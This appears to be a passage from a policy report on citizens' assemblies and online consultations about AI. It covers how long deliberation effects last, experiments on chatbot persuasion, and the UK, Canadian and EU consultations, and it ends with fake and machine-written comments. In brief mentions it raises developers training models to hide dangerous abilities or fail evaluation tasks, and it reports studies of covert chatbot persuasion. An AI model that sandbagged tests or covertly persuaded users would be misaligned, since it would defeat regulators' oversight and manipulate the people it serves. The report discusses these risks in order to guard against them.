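Fishkin and his co-authors don't think the reversion undermines deliberative polls as a form of consultation. The aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. This is a fair defence if a government treats the result as advice and acts on it soon, but it doesn't support a campaigner's claim, a year later, that the public has been persuaded. It also leaves open why people reverted. If they had forgotten their reasons, the original advice is still good, but if they had since heard better arguments, it may not be. A follow-up survey should therefore cover people's reasons as well as their opinions.

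A later edition, held online in June 2023, had more than 500 participants and covered elections and voting. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* gives results from about three months later. The last column below shows the change that remained divided by the original change.

| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
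| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

These figures overstate how well the effects of deliberation last, because the lab's summary covers only policy proposals on which the lasting change was significant compared with the control group's. Even on those proposals, about half the change had often disappeared within three months. The 2019 participants had lived through a pandemic and much of a presidential campaign before their follow-up, so the two studies' results may be more consistent than they seem.

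Knowledge may last longer than opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a Danish deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro. Participants retained what they had learned, including arguments they disagreed with, for at least three months.

Averages can also hide whether individuals have settled on a view. To check this, Jensen and Hansen (2021) correlated each person's answers across several surveys in a Danish poll on breast cancer screening. For 11 of 14 opinions, the correlation was weaker between the first two surveys than between later ones, which suggests that people had moved from improvised answers to firmer ones. Opinions on AI policy are probably just as improvised at the start, so the same measure would be useful there. The surveys should be about equally far apart, because answers given close together tend to match anyway.

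### Reframing and counter-argument

Political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested in 2003 whether conversation protects people against slanted framing. Participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests. Their opinions tended to follow the article. Talking to people who had read the same article made no difference, but talking to people who had read the other one eliminated the effect.

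Simon Niemeyer, who studied the jury on the Daintree road, argues that symbolic claims lost much of their force once jurors had worked through what the road did. These claims reduce a whole dispute to one vivid image, such as a ruined rainforest or a community cut off from the world. In AI policy, "Shut down the killer robots" and "Surrender to China" probably work the same way, and may weaken once members have to say which systems a rule would cover.

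In both findings, people had met the frames before they deliberated. A campaign that starts after the final vote is a harder test, and organisers can imitate one in a follow-up survey. They could ask a random half of the members about "a temporary safety pause" and the other half about "shutting down American AI", describing the policy identically to both, and do the same with the control group. If the wording shifts support by 20 points in the control group and 5 among the members, deliberation has made people harder to sway.

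Judgments should resist counter-arguments only when the counter-arguments are bad. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Members who have absorbed a false claim should be open to correction in the same way, so a follow-up should count changes of mind about facts separately from changes of mind about policy.

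### Chatbots between sessions

Members usually go home for a week or more between sessions, and anyone who wants to influence them during that time can use an AI model, which is cheap and can keep arguing indefinitely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further.

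The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. One model, limited to human speed and message length, made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. If ten assembly members each have one such conversation, they could return with more than 300 claims, far more than the information officers could check in a morning.

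Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months later. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Fading over ten months does little to protect an assembly that votes the following weekend.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use than these paid conversations on a set topic. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could fit this into the conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some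 of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that question, though a three-question scale showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten users of the covert version never saw the argument, because they never gave the chatbot an occasion to raise it. Those who did see it usually got only a brief mention, and they rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did.

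Assembly members lack part of this protection. Ordinary users seldom raise any given political topic, but someone who must vote on frontier AI in ten days has good reason to ask about it at length. Velez and colleagues came closer to that situation in another test, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved about half as far as in the open conversation on basic income, and 60% of the shift remained three weeks later.

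Suppose 10 of 40 members each have a conversation as effective as the open one, all pushing in the same direction. A 21-point shift among them would change about two votes, or a little over one if 60% of the shift lasts until the ballot. That would overturn a 21 to 19 result but not a 26 to 14 one. If all 40 members used the same slanted chatbot, it could change between five and eight votes.

Members may be harder to persuade than this assumes, because they have heard opposing witnesses and will talk to one another again before they vote. They may also be easier to persuade, because people don't treat a chatbot as an opponent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI model but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its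 mind. A conversation might also make members less sure of their vote without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbot conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, whereas attempts to strengthen those views had no such effect.

None of these experiments involved people in the middle of a deliberation. Researchers could run a similar experiment at the end of a large deliberative poll, after participants give their final answers. They would randomly assign half of the participants to a conversation with an AI model that argues against their view and half to a neutral conversation, and do the same with the controls. With 250 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for the comparison is about 12 points, or about 7 after adjusting for earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 with later ones. That would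 probably be enough to show whether deliberation halves the 21-point effect.

Until someone runs that test, organisers can start each session by asking members what arguments they have come across since the last one, and putting the strongest to a witness from the opposing side. The final vote should come at the end of a day of discussion. Velez and colleagues also note that any covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in what it writes, so outsiders can look for it. Organisers could put the same 20 questions about the assembly's topic to the main chatbots every week and ask the oversight committee to examine any sudden change in the answers.

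### Why a verdict on AI ages

A verdict combines a judgment about what is tolerable with beliefs about what AI can do, how well anyone can test it and what other countries are doing. The judgment may hold for years, but the beliefs can be wrong by the time the government replies. The Norwegian poll on AI in public services took place just before ChatGPT's release, and even the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress.

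Suppose an assembly votes 24 to 16 against requiring AI systems to get approval before release, because witnesses said that no current system could seriously help an amateur attack a hospital. If a system can do so six months later, the vote will support a policy that many members would reject, even if all 40 still think the same about risk and freedom. Conversely, a member who wanted a halt only because evaluators couldn't detect dangerous abilities would drop that demand if testing improved.

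A company or ministry that likes the old verdict will keep quoting it, and one that dislikes it will say that everything has changed. Nobody can tell which is right without a rule agreed in advance.

### Conditional recommendations

Members can write that rule themselves by recommending what should happen if AI reaches a certain point, in the form "if a model can do X, require Y". In the hospital example, the members themselves might judge that no company should release a system that lets an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Specialists then propose a test, and the members check that it captures what they meant.

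| Part | Wording | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The system breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, without expert help, in at least 15 of 50 attempts | Argument over whether a system is "dangerous" |
| Judge | An independent evaluator whom the regulator chooses and the developer pays through a levy | A company grading its own product |
| Requirement | No release until the version the public would use succeeds in fewer than 5 of 50 attempts | A ban with no way to end it |
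| Default | If the developer refuses the test, the regulator treats the condition as met | A reward for not looking |
| Review | The rule lapses after 18 months unless a panel renews it | A test that no longer means anything |

Using more attempts makes the test less likely to give the wrong result by chance. With 10 attempts and a threshold of 3 successes, a system whose true success rate is 20% would meet the condition by luck about a third of the time. With 50 attempts and a threshold of 15, this would happen about 6% of the time. A system that succeeds half the time would miss the threshold about 5% of the time in the 10-attempt test and almost never in the 50-attempt test. Evaluators should also keep the exact tasks secret, because a developer could otherwise train a system to fail them.

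A rule like this can unite members who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never manage such an attack loses nothing by supporting the rule, and someone who expects it next year gets the protection they want. But sceptics may approve the rule without thinking about its costs because they don't expect it to apply. Facilitators should ask everyone to imagine that the condition was met yesterday and a useful medical system is now on hold, and to vote on that basis. Just before the final vote, organisers should also ask evaluators whether any existing system already meets the condition. If one does, members should be told that they are voting on an immediate restriction.

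Conditional recommendations work only for developments that somebody foresaw. They also give specialists influence over the threshold, and companies that lobby after the report is delivered will concentrate on that threshold. An assembly should write perhaps five such recommendations, on the dangers it cares about most, and leave the rest to people who can meet again.

### Recalled and standing panels

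Recalling a panel means bringing the original members back for a day or two when the facts have changed. They already know the subject, so they can hear what is new and vote again on the same text. The French climate convention met again to rate the government's response, but an assembly on AI would also need to reconsider its own advice. The commissioner should set aside money for this at the start. The oversight committee should decide when to call the members back, because a sponsor will tend to recall only the panels whose verdicts it dislikes.

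Former members have drawbacks as judges of their own work. They may defend a text because they wrote it, some will have moved away, and lobbyists may know their names by then. Filling a third of the seats with new people, drawn from the volunteers who weren't selected, would bring in members with nothing to defend. The organisers should report the old and new members' votes separately. If the old members still back a recommendation that the newcomers reject after hearing the same evidence, loyalty to their own work may partly explain the difference.

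The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for the UK government to set up a permanent, properly resourced assembly on AI and society. The proposal came out of a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. It shows some demand for a permanent assembly among people who work on these questions, but it isn't evidence that one would give better or more lasting advice.

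A standing assembly can take up a new danger within weeks, but its permanence also gives interested parties time to influence it. Rotating the members limits this risk. With 60 seats, 18-month terms and 20 new members every six months, two-thirds of the assembly always has some experience, and no member serves long enough to be worth courting for years. The permanent staff are a greater risk because they will know more than any member and will choose much of what members read. They should also rotate, and they should answer to the oversight committee instead of a ministry.

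For a single bill, a recalled panel is probably enough and costs much less than a standing assembly. A standing assembly makes sense if a legislature expects to revise its AI rules every year and commits to replying to the assembly each time.

### A follow-up protocol

Organisers should publish the follow-up plan before the first session, so that nobody can choose the date or the test after seeing the results. The control group answers every survey too.

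| When | What to ask | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| End of the last session | Opinions, reasons and factual questions | The baseline for everything later |
| Three months later | The same, with the favourable and unfavourable labels assigned at random | Early fading and resistance to framing |
| Twelve months later | The same, plus any new fact that changed the person's mind | Whether the advice is still current |
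| Within three weeks of a major AI incident, or when a condition in a recommendation is met | The main policy questions and reasons | Whether to recall the panel |

Opinions can look more stable than they are when some participants don't answer the later surveys. Suppose 62% of 500 participants support approval before release at the end of the deliberation, and three months later 58% of the 400 who reply support it. Support appears to have fallen by 4 points. But if 65% of those 400 and 50% of the other 100 supported it at the end of the deliberation, support among those who replied fell by 7 points. If it fell by as much among the others, overall support is now 55%.

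So organisers should compare the same people over time, report what those missing from the follow-up thought at the end of the deliberation, and weight the replies to account for them. They should also recalculate the result on pessimistic assumptions about those who didn't reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their long-term follow-up. Paying participants for each survey and phoning those who don't answer will help more than any of these corrections.

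The measure to track after a deliberative poll is its effect relative to the control group. Losing half of that effect in three months is common enough that it shouldn't count as failure. A reasonable rule is that a judgment has failed to last if less than half the original effect remains at three months, even allowing for the margin of error. With 500 people in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, the margin is about 4 points. An original effect of 15 points would then fail if it fell below 3.5, and one of 8 points only if it vanished or reversed. Smaller effects are too uncertain to judge this way.

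At twelve months, the same result should have a milder consequence. Given what happened after America in One Room, organisers should expect most opinions to have reverted by then, and the commissioner should only need to stop describing the panel's conclusions as what the public thinks now. A reversal at any date is not a failure if participants cite a new fact as their reason and the controls who know that fact have changed their minds too. In that case, it is time to recall the panel.

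An assembly of 40 is too small for percentages to be useful, so organisers should repeat the vote and compare the counts. If each member has a one in ten chance of switching sides at random, a 26 to 14 majority will shift on average to about 25 to 15, and will lose six or more votes only about one time in a hundred. After a loss that large, organisers should ask the members who switched what changed their minds, and who or what they had been talking to.

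## Open online consultations and how replies are counted

An open consultation costs far less than an assembly and doesn't need a lottery to select participants. The replies can be useful as a collection of arguments, but officials and campaigners are often tempted to treat them as votes.

### Why replies don't measure support

Suppose exactly half of a country wants AI systems to need approval before release. One supporter in 2,000 replies to the consultation, but only one opponent in 20,000 does, because a campaign has encouraged supporters to reply. About 91% of the replies then favour approval. If the government extends the deadline and twice as many people on each side reply, the figure is still 91%. More replies would reduce the error in a random sample, but in an open consultation they may only make a wrong figure look more reliable.

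Officials can't correct the share of replies that support a proposal, because they don't know what fraction of supporters or opponents replied. The organisers of a civic lottery at least know how many invitation letters they sent. Weighting the replies by age or region doesn't solve the problem, since the people in each group who reply usually feel more strongly than those who don't. Platforms where participants vote on one another's statements have the same weakness if anyone can join.

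The value of an argument doesn't depend on reply rates. If one engineer explains how a developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability during a test, 5,000 signatures wouldn't make the explanation any better. A lottery would almost never pick that engineer, and organisers looking for witnesses may never have heard of them.

### Copyright and AI in the United Kingdom

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the British government asked how copyright law should treat the training of AI models. It offered four options and said it preferred to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), a statement to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports a little over 11,500 replies. Of these, 10,112 came through an online survey and the rest by email. Over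 3,000 replies used template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had handed out. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe a "well-coordinated campaign" by rights holders.

The last column of the table shows the largest effect the templates could have had, assuming that 3,000 template replies all came through the survey and favoured licensing.

| Option | All 10,112 survey replies | Without 3,000 replies for licensing |
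|---|---|---|
| Developers need a licence in all cases | 88% | 83% |
| No change to the law | 7% | 10% |
| Developers may train unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% | 4% |
| Developers may train, with no opt-out | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| No preference given | 1.5% | 2% |

Excluding 3,000 template replies leaves support for licensing at 83%, or (8,899 − 3,000) / (10,112 − 3,000). DSIT also describes the template replies as "just under a third" of the total, which would be nearer 3,800 and would put support at 81%. Copied text therefore did not create the majority among the respondents, since support would fall to half only if about 7,700 supporting replies were excluded.

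That doesn't mean most of the public wants mandatory licensing. There was roughly one reply for every 5,000 adults in the country. If half the public favoured licensing and those people were seven times as likely to reply as everyone else, about 88% of the replies would favour it. If only a fifth of the public did, they would have to be 29 times as likely to reply to produce the same share. Either ratio is plausible when one side includes thousands of people whose income is at stake. Removing the templates also doesn't correct for people whom the campaign persuaded to reply in their own words. DSIT acknowledges that the result partly reflects the large response from creators, and adds that most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two options that let developers train without a licence.

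After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every reply without using AI. About 80 officials read roughly 144 replies each and recorded the themes as well as the preferences. This gave ministers information that was missing from the percentages. For example, some respondents from AI and research also disliked the preferred option, because other countries had looser rules and they doubted that it would make Britain competitive.

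In March 2026 the government dropped it. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' rules. Ministers did not adopt mandatory licensing either. For now they are leaving the main rules on training unchanged, which only 7% of survey respondents had asked for.

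This is a reasonable way to treat a consultation, because the respondents gave ministers good reasons to doubt a plan, but being numerous didn't entitle them to write its replacement. It is harder to say whether the reasons or the pressure persuaded the government, because copyright and AI had meanwhile become a major subject of debate in Parliament.

### Canada's national AI strategy

In October 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, later published a summary. According to the French edition, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), over 11,300 people took part, 83% of them as individuals. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average participant answered fewer than six.

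The questions focused more on growth. One was about what support would let Canada's AI champions dominate the market. Another was about how Canada could strengthen public trust in AI, but none was about whether the systems deserve that trust. Three of the 26 questions came under safe systems and public trust, and three more under security.

ISED sorted the answers with survey software and four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People checked the work at several stages, and ISED reports that the system categorized answers correctly at least 90% of the time. ISED also took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output. The department says this approach saved several months.

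That saving depends on how many people would otherwise do the reading. At two minutes per answer, 64,600 answers take about 2,150 hours, or 27 hours each for a team of 80 like the British one. Even at five minutes per answer, the team would finish in about two weeks. Finding 80 trained officials who can read both English and French would be hard, but a government deciding its national AI strategy could probably do it.

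A bigger problem is that the summary rarely gives the number of people who held a view. For example, it reports that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent and worried about privacy and jobs, but a reader can't tell which concern was more common. Two outside analyses were meant to fill this gap.

*An Illusion of Consensus*, by the Canadian law professor Geist, examines the expert advice rather than the public's answers. The minister's task force of 28 experts had written 32 reports, which ISED summarised with the same models. Geist gave the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the official summary. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms. The official summary made trust and safety look like a settled goal and left out complaints about the government's slowness.

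The comparison is suggestive, but Geist was checking one machine summary against two others. He had also asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement, which chatbots usually find when asked. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that people slant summaries too, so an official's editing could have softened the text as easily as a model could.

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords in the public's answers. It found that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. Only 21% mentioned productivity, although ISED had listed AI adoption second among its themes. Anyone can repeat a count like this, which is its great advantage. But it can't show whether people are worried about a harm or dismissing it. "Privacy" counts as a harm even in an answer complaining that privacy rules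 hold companies back. People also tend to repeat the words of the question, and most of these questions were about the economy. The near tie is therefore poor evidence that Canadians are evenly divided, though it does suggest that concern about harm was common enough that a summary should say how common.

According to Attard-Frost in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, ISED didn't disclose the prompts, the criteria for each category, the thresholds or how people had checked the results. Respondents could not opt out of having a language model process their answers. ISED removed names from the published data but left in job descriptions and personal anecdotes that might reveal who wrote them. Still, as Scassa notes, the department promptly published the public's answers and the expert reports, without which critics could not have checked its work.

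Over 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more representative task force and a less slanted survey. Groups behind the letter boycotted the official consultation and set up a People's Consultation on AI, with a guide for holding local discussions. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* reports that the organisers delivered the submissions on 30 March 2026, almost two months after ISED published its summary. Several submitters raised job losses, and one asked for mandatory human rights assessments of AI systems in the public sector.

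Comparing 65 with 11,300 would be unfair, because one submission may represent a whole meeting. But the boycott excluded from the official data the views that its supporters thought were missing, and no method of sorting can recover them. Its supporters would have done better to send the official consultation a short reply objecting to the process, alongside the rival consultation. The objection would then have appeared in the published answers, where a journalist could count it.

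### The EU's code of practice

The European case is the closest to AI safety because part of the text deals with severe risks from the most capable models. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, but legislators added these models late and left the duties vague, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the law.

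The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a drafting process led by independent experts, whom the Commission's AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 participants joined after answering a call. In each round, the experts published a draft, discussed it with four working groups, took written comments for about two weeks and revised it. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

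Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The Commission's reason was that these companies would have to follow the code. This is a good reason to talk to them, since a safety test that no developer can carry out protects nobody. But developers also benefit from a weak test, and nobody from the other side attended to question what they said.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that the process had favoured the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list for the workshops. The other 350 or so organisations took part in crowded online meetings, where they had to submit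 questions beforehand and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. They couldn't unmute themselves and mostly reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used "the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops. Officials had promised in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share the workshop minutes with everyone, but the campaigners' sources said they never received them.

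Opinion outside the industry was mixed. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the law did not require the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but about 30 companies with their own workshops may have more influence than 350 organisations without them.

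Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the list of risks that companies must assess to an optional list, and the change appeared in the third draft. This shows that the two companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but not that the workshops were the reason. The chairs had 336 written submissions on the second draft, and may have had their own reasons for concentrating on dangers specific to the most capable models. To tell whether access to the workshops changed the text, outsiders would need to know which arguments persuaded the chairs and who made them.

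The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, CEPS, to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the same campaigners planned a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that both consultancies had conflicts of interest. Wavestone had won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written replies for the drafters. Someone in that role can leave out an argument without anyone noticing. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may still be a political problem.

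The companies' greatest advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign the code. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that leading US firms had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting. Because some officials measured the code's success by how many big companies signed it, companies could weaken it by threatening not to sign. After the final version appeared in July 2025, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" but that members of parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

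There is strong evidence that access was unequal, but only circumstantial evidence that this decided the content. To remove most of the suspicion while keeping its technical meetings with developers, a regulator should give everyone the same draft on the same day, publish the minutes within a week and invite a few independent specialists to each meeting. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the companies refuse to sign.

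### A procedure for sorting replies

Suppose a government is consulting on whether frontier AI systems should need approval before release. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask for reasons and evidence.** "Do you support approval?" invites a campaign to collect signatures. "Which dangerous abilities could a test before release miss?" and "What would a three-month delay cost you or the people you serve?" are harder to answer with a slogan. If ministers already prefer an option, they should admit it and ask what is wrong with it. Eight weeks is a sensible minimum, because, as Scassa points out, short deadlines favour people with time and resources.
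2. **Report individuals and organisations separately.** A union with 100,000 members and a consultancy with two employees may each send one reply. Organisations should state who funds them, what they stand to gain or lose, and whether their members or only their staff approved the reply.
3. **Group the templates without discarding them.** Someone who sends a copied letter is still a real person with a view, unlike a forged identity. The report should print each template's argument once, with the number of senders beside it. Officials should then read whatever the senders added, since many of the British replies built on a template instead of merely repeating it.
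4. **Publish the replies and the coding rules.** Respondents should know this before they write, and officials should remove details that could identify private individuals. The rules include the definition of each category and, if a model does the sorting, its version and prompts.
5. **Keep a record of changes.** For every change to the proposal, officials should name the argument that persuaded them, the replies that made it and any meeting where they heard it.

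Software can find most template replies by comparing short runs of words. It lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each reply, then divides the number of sequences that two replies share by the number that appear in either. If two replies have 200 sequences each and share 150, their similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. Officials might treat pairs above 0.5 as the same template and check pairs between 0.2 and 0.5 by hand. This method misses people who made a campaign's argument in their own words at its request, so the count of template replies is a minimum for the number of replies that campaigns prompted.

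### Checking a machine's work

ISED's success rate of at least 90% is a single figure for all categories, so it reveals little about any one of them. Suppose a government receives 10,000 answers, and 300 of them warn that people might lose control of AI. A model finds 240 of the 300. It also wrongly applies the label to 194 (2%) of the other 9,700 answers, perhaps because they mention control of data or borders.

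| | Answers that warn of losing control | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applies the label | 240 | 194 | 434 |
| Model doesn't apply it | 60 | 9,506 | 9,566 |

The model classifies about 97.5% of the answers correctly, but 45% of the answers it labels as containing the warning don't contain it. A report based on its count would put the share of answers containing the warning at 4.3% instead of 3%. A model that never applied the label would still be right 97% of the time, and the summary would omit the warning. Rare concerns are therefore the most likely to be lost, and in AI safety a rare concern may be the most important one.

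Having people check 400 random answers would not be enough, because only about 12 of them would contain the warning. It is better to draw one random sample from the answers that the model labelled and another from those it didn't. Say checkers read 200 of the 434 labelled answers and find that 110 are right, or 55%. They also read 1,000 of the 9,566 others and find six that the model missed. The estimated total is then

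0.55 × 434 + 0.006 × 9,566 ≈ 296,

which is very close to the true 300. Because the checkers found only six missed answers, the estimate is still rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 250 to 370. The report should print that range.

Two people should code each sampled answer separately, without seeing the model's label, since checkers who see a label tend to agree with it. If the two often disagree, the category is too vague and its percentages mean little. The checkers should also compare the model's error rates across groups. A model that misreads 10% of replies from everyone distorts the results less than one that misreads 3% from companies and 25% from people writing in their second language.

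A written summary needs its own check, because a model can sort every answer correctly and still describe the results badly. Officials could pick 50 sentences at random from the draft summary and look for the replies that support each one, which would expose invented or exaggerated claims. To find omissions like those Geist suspected, they could pick 100 replies at random and check whether the summary includes each one's main point. If most of the missing points came from critics of the government's plan, officials should rewrite the summary before ministers see it.

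## Fake and machine-written submissions

Even an accurate summary of the replies is misleading if the people named as senders didn't send them. This kind of fraud predates modern AI, but AI makes it cheaper and harder to spot.

### Four kinds of reply

**A real person who writes with AI.** Someone who struggles with formal English may ask a chatbot to turn an objection into a letter. If they read the letter and agree with it, it expresses their view just as a letter written with a friend's help would. But the software may make things up. The Contrarian describes an AI letter tool offered by a campaign for a corporate merger. After one writer's experience with it, the campaign promised to stop it "inventing or inferring personal details about a participant", and then apparently took it down.

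Thousands of real people sent template responses to the British copyright consultation, and the views they sent were their own.

**Using a real person's name without consent** corrupts the consultation, because it credits that person with a view they may reject. They then have to discover the submission and complain before anyone corrects the record.

**An invented person.** This corrupts the consultation too, and is harder to discover because there is no victim to complain.

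The damage a fake submission does depends on how officials use it. They can judge an argument on its merits, whoever sent it, but the value of testimony depends on the sender. For example, a letter might come from someone who claims to have watched an AI company ignore a failed safety test. If the letter were forged, it could mislead a regulator even if it were the only fake among 10,000 replies.

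Astroturfing means making organised or paid advocacy look like spontaneous public opinion, and it doesn't require forgery. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports on the funding of a group that fought rules to phase out gas water heaters around San Francisco. Even if every resident who wrote in meant what they said, regulators would want to know that an oil company had helped pay for the campaign. Paying to organise supporters is normal, and unions and charities do it too, but it becomes astroturfing when the organisers hide their role.

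### From swapped synonyms to GPT-2

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including millions from a campaign funded by the broadband industry (Arbel, 2021). A college student sent millions more, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article.

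The broadband companies had paid marketing firms to find supporters. Three of those firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, but the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Law&Crime reports that the investigation also did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law. A client can therefore order a large number of comments without asking where they come from and leave the legal risk to the contractor.

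Many of the 2017 fakes were crude. Software swapped synonyms into one sentence, so eight phrases with three versions each gave 3⁸ = 6,561 variants. Analysts could recognise the pattern afterwards, and they estimated that only about 800,000 comments were probably unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of those opposed the repeal. The FCC had repealed the rules by three votes to two.

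*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, by Weiss, describes an October 2019 test of whether comments written by better software would leave a recognizable pattern. Weiss adapted the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and had a program send its output to a federal website collecting comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55% of the 1,810 the site received. Weiss then withdrew the machine-written comments.

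Weiss also asked 108 paid online workers to distinguish the machine's comments from the others, after practising on easier examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Officials might do better, but they would have thousands of comments to read. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so fluent, relevant text stopped being good evidence of a human author years ago.

### Southern California, 2025

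The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters, to encourage a switch to electric ones. They estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The district's board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this proposal. In June the board rejected it by seven votes to five.

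Early in 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. The article, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, says CiviClick bills itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who had paid for it. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, a public opponent of the rules.

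The emails had made the district's staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule the officer's own agency had drafted. Several others appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. Neither proves fraud, because a careless mailing list could explain the first, and a platform may send its users' real letters from its own address.

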